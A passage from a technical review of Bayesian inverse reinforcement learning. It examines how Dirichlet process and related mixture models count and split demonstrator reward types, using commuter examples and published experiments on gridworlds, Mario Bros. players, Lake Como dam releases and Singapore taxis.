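Chaumeny and colleagues also simulated data from four normal components, one of which produced only 1% of the observations, and gave α a prior instead of fixing it. With 500 observations, their Dirichlet process mixtures put some probability on more than four components. With 10,000 observations the overestimation was clearer, and in some of the 50 simulated data sets the most probable number of components was above four.

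They found that the reported number of clusters depends heavily on how the analyst summarizes the result. A sampler produces thousands of groupings, and there are several ways to choose one to represent them. One method picks the grouping with the smallest average distance to all the sampled ones, measured by the variation of information, which gives tiny clusters very little weight. It returned exactly four clusters for all 50 of the large data sets, while another common method returned 161 for one of them. The choice of summary can therefore change the reported number far more than the inconsistency does.

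A recent theorem helps explain why the first method works. Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, considers n items drawn from K true components. If α is fixed and large enough, the number of clusters in the posterior grows in proportion to α·ln n, as it does in the prior. But the share of items in the surplus clusters, those outside the K largest, shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. Ascolani concludes that the grouping is close to the truth and that the number of groups is a peculiar way to summarise it.

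The proof of the reassuring part of the theory requires components that have the same shape and differ only in location, such as normal distributions with equal variance. Trajectory likelihoods do not meet this requirement, because changing a reward changes the whole pattern of probabilities over trajectories. So far, only the discouraging part of the theory covers IRL.

Analysts often ignore tiny clusters when counting. Miller and Harrison acknowledge that this tends to help, but object that it abandons the model, since it isn't clear which model, if any, would justify the procedure. Rajasekaran and colleagues do something similar in their IRL algorithm. It includes a resampling step meant to avoid generating too many unlikely clusters, so the number of clusters they obtain depends partly on that step.

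Pruning small clusters is also riskier when clustering demonstrators than when clustering trajectories. A cluster of one trip out of 200 contains ten choices, and an analyst loses little by dismissing it. With twenty commuters, the smallest possible cluster is one person, who is 5% of the group and may have made a hundred choices. That person may well be the only member of a real but rare type.

### Priors on α and on the number of types

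One remedy is to treat α as unknown. Finding many items in few clusters is evidence for a small α, which in turn makes extra clusters less likely. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, proved that this feedback can make the posterior settle on the true number of clusters in cases where a fixed α fails. As the data grow, the posterior for α shrinks towards 0.

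The conditions are strict. The components must have bounded ranges that don't overlap at all, and the model must have exactly the right form for them. In an example with one uniform component, the proof covers a gamma prior on α only if its rate is at least 38. An exponential distribution with that rate has a mean below 0.03, far less than the values of α that analysts usually choose. (The proof also covers a uniform prior on any bounded range.)

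Trajectories meet none of the conditions on the components. Both types of commuter can produce every possible trip, so their data overlap completely. The prior on α also takes effect slowly, because the penalty for each extra cluster is a factor that grows roughly like ln n, which is 3.0 for twenty commuters and 5.3 for 200 trips. Chaumeny and colleagues gave α an exponential prior with a mean of 1, and their Dirichlet process mixtures still produced too many clusters at 10,000 observations.

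Miller and Harrison prefer to put a prior directly on the number of types, K. Their model, called a mixture of finite mixtures, draws K from a distribution over the positive integers, then draws the K shares and rewards. If the components have the right form and the mixture is identifiable, the posterior on K converges to the true number of types under very general conditions. The sampler is nearly the same as for a Dirichlet process mixture, so IRL code written for that mixture would need little change.

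Switching to another nonparametric prior is less promising. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (Alamichel, Bystrova and colleagues, 2022) extended the inconsistency result to a broad family of alternatives, including finite approximations of the Dirichlet process with a high upper limit on K. It also showed that an existing procedure for merging and discarding small clusters after the fit gives a consistent count for several of these models. Reflecting this work, *CliPS* (2026), a paper on describing the clusters in a fitted mixture, recommends either a prior on the number of components or a Dirichlet process mixture "provided that a prior is placed on the concentration parameter".

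All these guarantees fail if the components have the wrong form. Chaumeny and colleagues fitted a model whose clusters could not represent correlation between two variables, although the variables were correlated in one of the four true components. Both kinds of mixture produced too many clusters. Even the variation-of-information summary gave seven in most cases, because the model used four clusters to cover the correlated component. Chaumeny and colleagues also cite a proof by Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2021) that under such errors the number of clusters from a mixture of finite mixtures grows without limit.

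For IRL this may be the more serious problem, because the Boltzmann formula only approximates how people choose. A commuter who chooses carefully on unfamiliar roads and out of habit on familiar ones leaves a record that no single reward fits exactly. A prior on α or K would not prevent the model from adding a cluster to account for the difference.

### Counts in IRL experiments

Choi and Kim tested their per-trajectory model on an 8 × 8 grid divided into 16 square regions, each of which could carry a reward. They generated ten random problems with three reward functions each. Every trajectory had 40 steps, and each of the three agents supplied between 2 and 12 trajectories, so the model had 6 to 36 trajectories to cluster. Under a Chinese restaurant process with α = 1, the expected number of clusters would rise from 2.5 to 4.2 over that range, while a model that clustered the three agents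 would have a constant expected number of 1.8. Choi and Kim do not report the α they used, and they show the number of clusters only in a graph.

With few trajectories per agent, the clusters matched the agents poorly, and the inferred rewards were no better than those from fitting each trajectory separately. Both improved with more trajectories per agent. Each trajectory still had only 40 steps, so the improvement must have come from better estimates of the clusters' rewards, not from more evidence in each trajectory.

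Their second experiment simulated three drivers on a three-lane highway. Two drove fast and avoided collisions, one in the left lane and the other in the right. The third drove slowly and tried to hit other cars. Each driver supplied three trajectories of 40 steps. Over ten data sets, the model found an average of 3.3 clusters with a uniform prior on the reward weights and 3.1 with a normal prior.

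The standard errors, 0.15 and 0.10, match a case in which the uniform prior produced four clusters in three of the ten data sets, the normal prior produced four in one, and both produced three in the rest. If so, the excess was one extra cluster in a minority of data sets. The base distribution also appears to affect the count, although the difference between the two priors is too small to be reliable with ten data sets.

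The EM method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues used an average of 2.2 clusters when limited to three and 3.1 when limited to six. Choi and Kim attribute its poor results to fits that got stuck in local optima, so a wrong count can come from the search procedure as well as from the model.

Katupilla and Lakshminath (July 2026) show in more detail how the settings affect the count. Using data with two types and 20 steps per trajectory, they varied the number of sweeps (passes through all the trajectories), the size of the sampler's proposed changes to the reward weights, and α. The table lists their counts beside those from the highway.

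| Experiment | True types | Trajectories | Clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choi and Kim, highway, uniform prior | 3 | 9 | 3.3 on average |
| Choi and Kim, highway, normal prior | 3 | 9 | 3.1 on average |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath, α = 5, 500 sweeps | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath, α = 1, 3 or 5, 300 sweeps | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Katupilla and Lakshminath, α = 7 or 10, 300 sweeps | 2 | 20 | 4 |
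| Katupilla and Lakshminath, 16 parallel workers, 100 sweeps | 2 | 20 | 16–18 |

Raising α from 1 to 10 increases the expected number of clusters for 20 items under the prior from 3.6 to 11.3, but the inferred number rose only from 3 to 4, so the data clearly limited the prior's effect. Proposing very small changes to the weights also produced four clusters at α = 5, which suggests that the sampler had not finished exploring.

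Katupilla and Lakshminath attribute the difference between three clusters at 300 sweeps and two at 500 to run length. Their other results don't fit this explanation well. They report that the main run had reached two clusters by about sweep 250, and that a separate run of only 100 sweeps matched the true groups better than the 300-sweep run did (agreement of 0.80 against 0.46). Random variation between runs would explain these figures at least as well. The comparison of settings used a single random seed, and the paper reports one run for each setting, so the comparison can't separate the effect of α or run length from chance. It also doesn't support the conclusion that α = 5 "robustly" recovers two types, since the 300-sweep run with that value found three.

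The results with three types have a similar problem. The paper states that the sampler identified three clusters in all runs. But it also reports that on the second grid the sampler held three clusters only between about sweeps 150 and 250, and then kept merging two of them.

The count of 16 to 18 comes from a programming fault. To save time, Katupilla and Lakshminath divided the trajectories among parallel workers, each of which updated its own copy of the reward weights. After every sweep, the program treated two workers' clusters as the same only if their weights agreed to within a millionth. The random updates almost always made the weights differ by more than that, so the program recorded the same cluster separately for each worker. With 16 workers and 20 trajectories, the count was close to the number of workers, regardless of the number of types. The error in the reward weights hardly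 changed, so an analyst who checked only the rewards would have missed the fault.

None of the IRL experiments discussed so far fits both models to the same trajectories, although such a comparison may exist elsewhere. Ramponi and colleagues compared their per-person method with a per-trajectory one, but both methods fixed the number of types, K, in advance, so the comparison can't show how the choice affects K.

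The existing simulations would also be poor tests of a per-person model. Choi and Kim's highway and gridworld simulations each had three agents and three rewards, so a model with one label per agent could not have found more than three clusters, whatever its prior. Katupilla and Lakshminath don't say whether their data with two types came from one expert per type, but if it did, the limit would have been two. To show whether labelling people gives a more accurate count, a simulation would need many more people than types, with several trajectories from each person.

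## When is one person split into several spurious types?

A spurious split occurs when a model assigns one person's trajectories to several clusters even though one reward produced them all. The per-person model can't make this error, because all of a person's trajectories share a label. The per-trajectory model makes it when separate rewards improve the fit by more than the prior penalises them.

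### The split condition

Suppose that a cluster of n trajectories breaks into two groups, A and B, with n_A and n_B members. By the formula for the probability of a grouping, the break multiplies the prior probability by

α · (n_A − 1)! · (n_B − 1)! / (n − 1)!.

*Splitting and Merging Components of a Nonconjugate Dirichlet Process Mixture Model* (Jain and Neal, 2007) uses this ratio when its sampler proposes splitting a cluster. If B is a single trajectory, the ratio is α/(n − 1). With α = 1, there is no penalty for splitting a trajectory from a cluster of two, but the penalty is a factor of 99 for a cluster of 100.

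The other half of the comparison is the marginal likelihood, m(A), which is the probability of all the choices in A, averaged over the rewards in the base distribution. The split is more probable than the single cluster if

m(A) · m(B) / m(A and B together) > (n − 1)! / [α · (n_A − 1)! · (n_B − 1)!].

For a single departing trajectory, the right-hand side is (n − 1)/α. The averaging over rewards is essential because two best-fitting rewards always fit at least as well as one, so comparing best fits would never count against a split. With averaging, a split fits similar trajectories worse than a single cluster does, because the new cluster has to spread its predictions over every reward it might have.

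A trajectory can also move from its cluster of n members to an existing cluster of n_B members. This multiplies the prior by n_B/(n − 1), which does not depend on the concentration parameter. The move raises the prior whenever the other cluster is larger than what remains of the old one.

With α = 1, the prior probability that one person's M trajectories all share a cluster is 1/M. Other people's trajectories don't change this probability, because the prior doesn't depend on the order of the trajectories, so this person's can be treated as arriving first. For five trajectories, the probability is 20% with α = 1, 41% with α = 0.5, and 0.8% with α = 5, the value in Katupilla and Lakshminath's main experiments.

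### Two trips by one commuter

A commuter takes the quiet road at 8 of 10 junctions on one trip and at 4 of 10 on the next. If the base distribution spreads p evenly between 0 and 1, the marginal likelihood of q quiet choices out of H is

m = q! · (H − q)! / (H + 1)!.

This gives 1/495 for the first trip, 1/2,310 for the second, and 1/2,645,370 for the two together (12 quiet choices out of 20). The data are therefore 2,645,370 / (495 × 2,310), or about 2.3, times as likely under separate rewards as under a shared one. The prior odds for splitting a pair are α to 1, so with α = 1 the split has a posterior probability of 0.70.

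A gap of this size is not rare. A commuter with p = 0.6 on every trip would produce a gap of four or more quiet roads in about 11% of pairs of trips. The table gives the same calculation for other pairs.

| Quiet choices on the two trips | Odds from the data for separate rewards | Probability of a split, α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 0.47 to 1 | 32% |
| 8 of 10 and 4 of 10 | 2.3 to 1 | 70% |
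| 70 of 100 and 70 of 100 | 0.16 to 1 | 14% |
| 75 of 100 and 65 of 100 | 0.52 to 1 | 34% |
| 80 of 100 and 40 of 100 | 4.4 million to 1 | over 99.9% |
| 750 of 1,000 and 650 of 1,000 | 7,800 to 1 | 99.99% |

If one trip has 80 quiet choices out of 100 and another has 40, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, so a split reflects some real difference between the trips. Shares of 75% and 65% look as if they come from one reward when each trip has 100 choices, but not when each has 1,000.

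Longer trips therefore reduce splits caused by chance but increase splits caused by small, real changes in taste. If a commuter has p = 0.7 on both trips, the data favour separate rewards in about 22% of pairs with ten choices per trip, and in about 6% with 100. But if the commuter's p moves between 0.65 and 0.75 with the weather, the model will infer two types from long trips, where most analysts would see one person with a slightly variable taste.

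The more trips a commuter makes, the more evidence it takes to split one of them off into its own cluster. In the earlier example, with four trips of seven quiet roads each and a fifth trip of four, the data are only 1.7 times as likely if the odd trip has a separate reward. With α = 1, that ratio would have to exceed 4, so if these five trips were the only data, the odd trip would probably remain in the same cluster as the others.

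### Short and uninformative trajectories

An unusual trip is much more likely to be separated from a commuter's other trips in a mixed group, where it can join an existing cluster. Suppose the analyst knows that half the trips come from a type with p = 0.7 and half from a type with p = 0.3. A ten-choice trip by a quiet-loving commuter then goes to the wrong type with an average probability of 13%. If the sampler draws a label for each trip, the labels disagree 51% of the time for a commuter with five trips and 76% of the time for one with ten. The model therefore places about half of the five-trip commuters in both types, even though both types exist and it has their rewards exactly right.

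An uninformative trajectory is a more extreme case. If roadworks close one of the two roads at every junction, the commuter has no choices to make, so the trip has the same probability under every reward. The restaurant rule alone then determines the trip's label. With two clusters of equal size, the trip joins each with probability close to one half, whatever the commuter did on other trips.

An analyst who looks at the label probabilities will see that the closed-road trip's label is uncertain. The split is misleading if the analyst reports a single grouping and treats each of its labels as a finding.

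Behaviour that overlaps between types has a similar effect. In Katupilla and Lakshminath's three-type experiment, the sampler found the correct number of clusters, but they only partly matched the types, so at least one type's ten trajectories must have been split across clusters. They tried values of α from 5 to 15, but the match did not improve. This is expected if many trajectories fit two rewards about equally well, since α affects only the chance of opening a new cluster.

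### Different starting points and goals

A person's trajectories may start in different places and therefore show different parts of the same reward. Suppose one of the commuter's trips involves only choices between quiet and fast roads, and the next only choices between toll roads and free ones. The first trip depends on the weight for quietness and the second on the weight for tolls. If the base distribution draws the two weights independently, the marginal likelihood of both trips under one shared reward equals the product of their separate marginal likelihoods. The data then do not favour one reward over two, and with α = 1 the model splits the pair half the time.

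Two trips by the same person are less likely to be split into separate types when they cover the same kind of junction. In the first row of the table, a pair of matching ten-choice trips favours a shared reward by about 2 to 1, because both trips provide similar evidence about the same weight.

This could have happened in Choi and Kim's gridworld experiment. Each trajectory started in a random cell, and each of the 16 regions had a 20% chance of carrying a reward, so a typical agent had rewards in about three regions. An agent that starts next to one of them may spend its 40 steps there and reveal little about the others. This may partly explain why the clusters matched the agents poorly when each agent had few trajectories, although Choi and Kim attribute the result only to sparse data.

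Leaving a goal out of the model causes a different problem. Suppose the commuter sometimes has to stop at a depot reachable only by taking the fast road at the last four junctions. At the other six junctions the commuter takes the quiet road 70% of the time as usual, so the trip will contain about four quiet roads out of ten. A model without the depot will infer a weaker preference for quiet roads. If the analyst includes the depot in the decision process for that trip, the last four choices are forced. They then have probability 1 under every reward, so they no longer count as evidence about the commuter's preferences.

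Rajasekaran and colleagues note that clusters "may also hint at unmodeled reward feature", which would explain all the demonstrations better if the model included it. An extra cluster is then a useful sign that the model is missing something, but it would be a mistake to count it as another type of person. If a person really wants different things on different trips, however, the additional reward does exist.

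The setting can also affect the likelihood of a trajectory through the number of choice points it passes, because the Boltzmann formula assigns probabilities one action at a time. Arora and colleagues call this label bias and prefer the maximum-entropy formula of Ziebart and colleagues, which assigns probabilities to whole trajectories.

A small example shows how label bias could split one person into two types. From one starting point, a quiet road leads to two equally good routes and a fast road leads to one. A commuter who picks evenly among the three complete routes takes the quiet road two-thirds of the time. The Boltzmann formula, as Choi and Kim use it, gives both roads the same value and predicts one-half, so fitting the model to these choices produces an apparent taste for quiet of about 0.69 (with β = 1). From a starting point where each road leads to a single route, the same commuter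 chooses evenly and appears to have no preference.

The objection applies only if people choose among complete routes. For a commuter who decides at each junction, the Boltzmann formula is correct. Katupilla and Lakshminath's version should also be less vulnerable to the objection, because they compute Q-values by soft value iteration, which normally values a road more highly when more good options lie beyond it.

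### Small, stable differences within a type

Enough data will separate even the commuters with p = 0.65 and p = 0.75 from the earlier example. Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, demonstrate the effect with coin-like trials. One hypothesis fixes the probability of success at exactly 0.5, and the other spreads it evenly between 0 and 1, as the base distribution does for the commuters. The data are generated with probability 0.51, which represents a true value of 0.5 with slight contamination. The analysis favours the first hypothesis when there are few trials, but the probability of that hypothesis goes to 0 as the number of trials grows. If exactly 51% of trials succeed, their formula starts to favour the second hypothesis at about 24,000 trials.

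In a mixture model, the same sensitivity produces extra clusters. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*, conjecture that their theorem about unlimited growth in the number of components in finite mixtures also holds for Dirichlet process mixtures. Capping the number of components doesn't solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the cap.

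The theorem requires, among other technical conditions, that different mixtures of the components produce different data distributions. Trajectories with few choices can violate this condition, so the theorem can't be applied to IRL without further work. The theorem is still a reason to be cautious about a type count that keeps rising as the data grow.

These extra clusters also split up individual people's trips. Suppose the model has separated the quiet-loving commuters into two clusters, one with p = 0.65 and one with p = 0.75. A commuter with p = 0.7 lies almost exactly between them. Each of their trips is about equally likely to go to either cluster, so five trips all land in the same one only about 6% of the time. Making each trip longer doesn't help, because the commuter's true share remains near the boundary. The per-person model might also create both clusters, but it would have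 to put all of the commuter's trips in one of them.

Miller and Dunson's remedy is to ask whether the data are close to what the model would produce, instead of treating them as an exact sample from it. In practice, they raise the likelihood to a power below 1, which reduces the effective number of observations. For a tolerance of ε, their formula caps that number at 1/(2ε²), which is 200 when ε is five percentage points. Applied separately to each of the 1,000-choice trips in the table, it would leave about 167 effective choices per trip. The odds for separate rewards would then fall from 7,800:1 to about 0.9:1.

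This use of the formula goes beyond Miller and Dunson's example, which tests a single probability near 0.5. They also tried the method on a mixture whose two true components differed slightly in shape from the model's. As the data grew, the ordinary posterior shifted towards more and more components, while the adjusted one stabilised at two. The drawback is that the analyst must decide in advance how large a difference to ignore.

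### Changes in decision noise

A tired or distracted commuter may choose less reliably while wanting the same thing, which lowers β in the Boltzmann formula. With w = 0.85, a commuter whose β drops from 1 to 0.3 takes the quiet road 56% of the time instead of 70%.

A model with a fixed β can represent the drop only as a change of reward. Choi and Kim use one confidence parameter for all trajectories, and Katupilla and Lakshminath set β to 5 throughout. If β stays at 1 in the commuter model, the tired trips seem to come from someone with w = 0.25. Two trips with 70 and 56 quiet roads out of 100 favour separate rewards by 1.4 to 1, and longer trips would make the apparent difference clearer.

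Because β only scales the reward weights, a change in noise alone should produce clusters whose weights differ only by a constant factor. An analyst who finds two such clusters has reason to suspect noise, especially if the same people appear in both. Katupilla and Lakshminath rescale all the weight vectors to the same length before measuring error, so their error measure would not detect this kind of split.

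Letting β vary between trajectories would remove this cause if the model could separate noise from reward. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) gives the reward and the noise parameter separate priors. It also requires the state rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, so a change in reliability can't be mistaken for a change in the overall size of the reward. Choi and Kim note that this method estimates a reward for each trajectory without trying to group the trajectories, so it does not produce a count of types.

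The separation wouldn't work for the commuter, because no amount of data on quiet and fast roads can show whether someone at 56% is tired or cares less about quiet.

### Samplers that have not converged

The causes so far affect the posterior itself. A sampler that has not run long enough can also produce a split that has low posterior probability. The usual algorithms move one trajectory at a time, so merging two clusters of ten means passing through a series of intermediate groupings, some of which may be improbable.

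Jain and Neal tested such a sampler on six body measurements from 74 beetles of three species, with α = 1. All the beetles started in one cluster and stayed there for 5,000 iterations. A sampler that could also split and merge whole clusters found three clusters in the correct proportions within 20 iterations. With a different base distribution, the ordinary sampler found the three species almost at once, then became stuck in an improbable two-cluster grouping.

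The sampler found too few clusters in both of these runs, so the runs are not direct evidence that slow sampling creates spurious types. But they show that the number of clusters can depend on where the sampler starts. When Jain and Neal started the ordinary sampler from the three-cluster grouping, it stayed there. For the same reason, a sampler that starts with each trajectory in its own cluster could stop before it has merged all the clusters that belong together.

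Slow merging may also explain some of the extra clusters in Katupilla and Lakshminath's 300-sweep runs, though not the 16 to 18 clusters their parallel program produced. They plan to add split-and-merge moves.

### The Mario Bros. games

Choi and Kim tested their model on three trajectories from each of four players of the video game Mario Bros. The expert collected coins and killed enemies, the coin collector avoided killing, the enemy killer avoided coins, and "speedy Gonzales" avoided both. The reward had eight features, including reaching the end of the level, being killed, collecting a coin and killing an enemy. Choi and Kim had a simulator but no complete model of the game, so they replaced the usual planning step with a method that doesn't need such a model.

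The table gives the cluster number of each player's three trajectories under their model and under the EM method of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which they ran with two limits on the number of clusters. The numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Player | Choi and Kim | EM, at most 4 clusters | EM, at most 8 clusters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Coin collector | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 |
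| Enemy killer | 3, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Speedy Gonzales | 5, 5, 5 | 3, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 3 |

Choi and Kim's model found five clusters for four players and split two players across clusters. One of the coin collector's trajectories joined the expert's cluster, and one of the enemy killer's trajectories formed its own cluster. Choi and Kim count only the coin collector's trajectory as an error, writing that the model "was incorrect on only one trajectory".

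Choi and Kim's count is correct under a common scoring rule that labels each cluster with its most frequent player and counts the trajectories that don't match. A cluster with one member always matches its own label, so the enemy killer's third trajectory counts as correct. The rule would give a perfect score to a model that put all twelve trajectories in separate clusters. On the scale used for Katupilla and Lakshminath's results, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, Choi and Kim's clusters score 0.63 for agreement with the players. Both EM fits score 0.33, so Choi and Kim's model still did considerably better than EM.

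The prior did little to prevent the two splits. The model's clusters have 4, 2, 2, 1 and 3 members, so the prior probability of its grouping is proportional to α⁵ · 3! · 1! · 1! · 0! · 2! = 12α⁵. The true grouping has four clusters of three, which gives α⁴ · (2!)⁴ = 16α⁴. The prior odds of the model's grouping against the true one are therefore 0.75α to 1.

These odds combine two moves. Giving the enemy killer's trajectory its own cluster multiplies the prior by α/2, in line with the rule for leaving a cluster of three. Moving the coin collector's trajectory to the expert's cluster multiplies it by 3/2, so the prior favours that error. With α = 1, the data needed to favour the wrong grouping by only 4 to 3 to overcome the prior, and with any α above 4/3 the prior itself favoured the wrong grouping. The paper doesn't report α, but Choi and Kim have posted their Matlab code, so an analyst with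 similar game records could test how much its value matters.

The data probably played a part too. In all three fits, the coin collector's first trajectory shares a cluster with the expert's, and the enemy killer's third is in a different cluster from the other two. The EM method has no restaurant rule, so these two games must have looked unusual for their players. Choi and Kim don't describe the individual games, but a level with few enemies, or enemies that block the way, could make a player's style hard to recognise.

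The rewards for the enemy killer's two clusters suggest that they represent one style. Both give killing an enemy a weight of 1.00, and both give collecting a coin a negative weight, −1.00 in one and −0.42 in the other. When Choi and Kim had a program play 20 random levels under each reward, it averaged 2.80 enemies killed and 7.55 coins collected with the first, and 1.90 and 7.85 with the second. Since the second reward is based on a single game, differences of this size are weak evidence for a fifth style.

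A model with one label per player could not have produced this result. It would have had only 15 possible groupings instead of about 4.2 million, and none of the 15 has more than four clusters or puts a player in two of them. If the enemy killer did change aims in the third game, the model could not have shown the change. It could also have merged two players, which is the opposite mistake to splitting one. With α = 1, it gives the true grouping the same prior probability as one that puts the expert and the coin collector together, so only the data could have separated them.

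## What goes wrong if a person's reward really changes between trajectories?

Suppose a commuter has the quiet-loving reward (p = 0.7) on half of all days and the opposite reward (p = 0.3) on the other half. Over many trips, about half of the commuter's choices are quiet, so the per-person model fits p near 0.5, which means w near 0, a reward the commuter doesn't have on any day. This is the same averaging problem that occurs in a mixed pool, but it happens within one person, so knowing who made each trip doesn't prevent it.

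The averaged reward predicts the commuter's monthly total of quiet roads well, but individual mornings less well. If the commuter takes the quiet road at the first three junctions, the odds are 12.7 to 1 that this is a quiet day. The chance of another quiet road at the fourth junction is then 67%, but the per-person model still predicts 50%.

The fit also averages choice probabilities, not reward weights. A commuter who alternates between p = 0.7 and p = 0.95 has reward weights of 0.85 and 2.94, which average 1.90. The average share of quiet roads is 0.825, which gives a fitted weight of 1.55.

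More data can make the error worse. In the earlier restaurant example, with ten other commuters in cluster A (p = 0.7), nine in cluster B (p = 0.3), and α = 1, the half-and-half commuter opens a new cluster with probability 42% after five trips with 25 quiet roads out of 50. After ten trips with 50 quiet roads out of 100, the probability is 98%.

An analyst who has fixed the number of types at two has to assign the commuter to A or B. Ten typical trips, six on quiet days and four on fast days, contain 54 quiet roads, which favours the quiet-loving type by about 880 to 1. Four quiet days and six fast ones would favour the other type just as strongly, so the label looks certain but depends on which days the analyst happened to record.

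### Composite types

Commuters who mix the same two rewards in different proportions have different averages, and the per-person model can create a spurious type for each average. The table shows five such commuters, each making trips of ten choices. The last column gives the variance for a steady commuter with the same average.

| Share of quiet-loving days | Average share of quiet roads | Variance of quiet roads per trip | Variance if steady |
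| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| 0% | 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

After 50 trips each, the commuters in the first two rows would typically have taken 350 and 300 quiet roads out of 500. These totals favour separate rewards by about 18 to 1. With enough trips, the per-person model would find five types among these commuters, although they have only two rewards between them.

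The per-person model can also find too few types, because it counts distinguishable blends of rewards rather than the rewards themselves. If every commuter splits the days evenly between two rewards, all of them have the same average, and the model finds only one type.

Statisticians have studied the same problem in mixed membership models, which give each individual their own weights over a set of shared profiles. *Exponential Family Mixed Membership Models for Soft Clustering of Multivariate Data* (2016) notes that an ordinary finite mixture can reproduce any such model, but only with many more components, one for each way of allocating profiles to a person's observations. With two rewards, five trips would need 32 components and ten would need 1,024, each specifying a reward for every trip. The per-person model has no such components, so it can only average over a person's trips.

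Composite types are hard to rule out in real data. Researchers extended the method of Ramponi and colleagues and applied it to ten people, who each recorded 50 drives of 40 seconds in a highway simulator. They gave each driver one label and set K to 4. One cluster contained three drivers and had a high weight on keeping to the right and some weight on having a clear road ahead. Another had most of its weight on the clear road, and one driver, alone in a cluster, seemed to care only about keeping right.

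The three drivers probably cared about both aims at once, since they kept right and pulled out to overtake slow vehicles. But a driver who alternated between the two aims might have received similar weights, and a model with one label per driver can't distinguish between these explanations.

### The variance between trips

Alternating between rewards does leave a trace. If a person's p varies from trip to trip around an average of p̄, the number of quiet roads per trip has variance

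H·p̄·(1 − p̄) + H·(H − 1)·Var(p).

For a person whose reward doesn't change, the variance has only the first term. For the half-and-half commuter, Var(p) is 0.04, so the total is 2.5 + 90 × 0.04 = 6.1. The per-person model predicts 2.5, so an analyst can check the model by comparing that prediction with the observed variance. With one choice per trip, the second term is zero, and the analyst can't detect the change in reward from the variance.

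The variance shows that something changes between trips but not what. A commuter whose p varied uniformly between about 0.15 and 0.85 would have nearly the same variance as one who alternated between two rewards. Their full distributions of totals would also differ only slightly. For example, the first commuter would take exactly five quiet roads on 13% of trips, and the second on 10%.

### Lake Como

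The study of highway drivers also looked for changes in one agent's reward over time. It used daily records of water levels, inflows and releases at Lake Como in northern Italy from 1946 to 2010. The agent was the dam's operator, who has to balance flooding on the shore against the water supply downstream and the risk of drought. Each year counted as one trajectory, and the reward had three weights that summed to one.

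Their method cuts the sequence of years into k consecutive stretches, where the analyst chooses k, and fits a separate reward to each. It solves an IRL problem for every possible stretch, about 2,000 problems for 65 years, and then finds the best set of cuts. With k = 1, it fits one reward to the whole record, as would a model that gives the operator a single label. The table compares that reward with the rewards for the last three stretches when k = 5.

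| Years | Flood risk | Water demand | Drought risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1946–2010, one reward | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| 1960–1988 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| 1989–2002 | 0.94 | 0.06 for the two together | |
| 2003–2010 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The single reward gives floods about half the weight, which doesn't match any of these three periods. Yet it had passed an outside check, in which the researchers compared the historical record with a set of control policies that make the best possible trade-offs and found that the record leaned towards avoiding floods at the expense of supply. This kind of check won't reveal that the single reward combines several rewards, because it can still be an accurate average of them.

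The researchers link the change in 1989 to a record flood in 1987, and the change in 2003 to a drying climate and the droughts of 2003, 2005 and 2006. These explanations are plausible, but they aren't independent confirmation of the changes. The fit improved most when going from one stretch to two, and later gains suggested four or five. The researchers picked five because they found it easiest to interpret in light of known events. They also ask why the flood-averse period starts in 1989 rather than 1988.

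A record of 65 years is also longer than most careers, so "the operator" was probably several people in succession. Some of the changes could then be differences between people, and a model with one label per person could represent those differences if the records named each operator.

Requiring each stretch of trajectories to be consecutive works well for an institution that changes its priorities every decade or so. It would work badly for the commuter, because a reward that alternates from day to day would require a cut after almost every trip, and each stretch would get its own reward even when an earlier reward had returned.

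### Switches within a trajectory

Nguyen and colleagues let the reward change during a trajectory, with K fixed, and tested this on two simulated 5 × 5 grids. On the first, the agent preferred either land or water and could change its preference at two cells. On the second, it was either heading for a destination or returning to its starting point, and barriers could make it turn back. On both grids, their model fitted the trajectories almost as well as the true rewards and switching probabilities did, and clearly better than a version with one reward per trajectory. On the second grid, they withheld every trajectory that passed through one of the barrier cells, and the model still estimated the switching probability there accurately.

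They then used GPS records from 59 Singapore taxis with the same origin and destination, on a network of 193 road segments. The switching model found one reward for driving directly to the destination and another for detouring along certain roads. Drivers with the detour reward tended to keep it at low speeds and switch away from it at high speeds. When each trajectory was limited to one reward, both fitted rewards were for driving directly, so the model missed the detour reward. Each taxi seems to have supplied a single trajectory, so a model with one reward per driver would have missed it too.

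The taxi result is weaker evidence than the simulations because Nguyen and colleagues scored both models on all 59 trajectories, including the ones used for fitting. The switching model contains the other as a special case, so its better fit to those trajectories is not surprising. When they allowed three rewards, two came out similar, which gives some support to stopping at two.

The *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (PRISM) also labels individual steps. It uses a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of earlier steps forward, so a switch can depend on everything that has happened so far. One test simulated an agent that heads for a goal but may give up. Each encounter with a barrier adds one to a hidden count c, and the probability of switching is 0.15c, capped at 0.9. The researchers generated 1,024 trajectories and compared the values of states under the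 true and recovered rewards.

A single reward had an average error of 2.06 for the goal and 6.74 for giving up, compared with 2.40 and 5.60 for PRISM. According to the paper's text, PRISM had the lowest error for both aims, but the single reward did better on the goal. The single reward described one aim well and the other badly, so forcing one reward on an agent with two aims doesn't always produce a compromise halfway between them.

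The main test used ten thirsty mice, which explored a 127-node labyrinth in the dark for seven hours. A port supplied water at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers cut the records into 238 trajectories of 500 steps and fitted three rewards (K = 3), which corresponded to seeking water, returning home and exploring.

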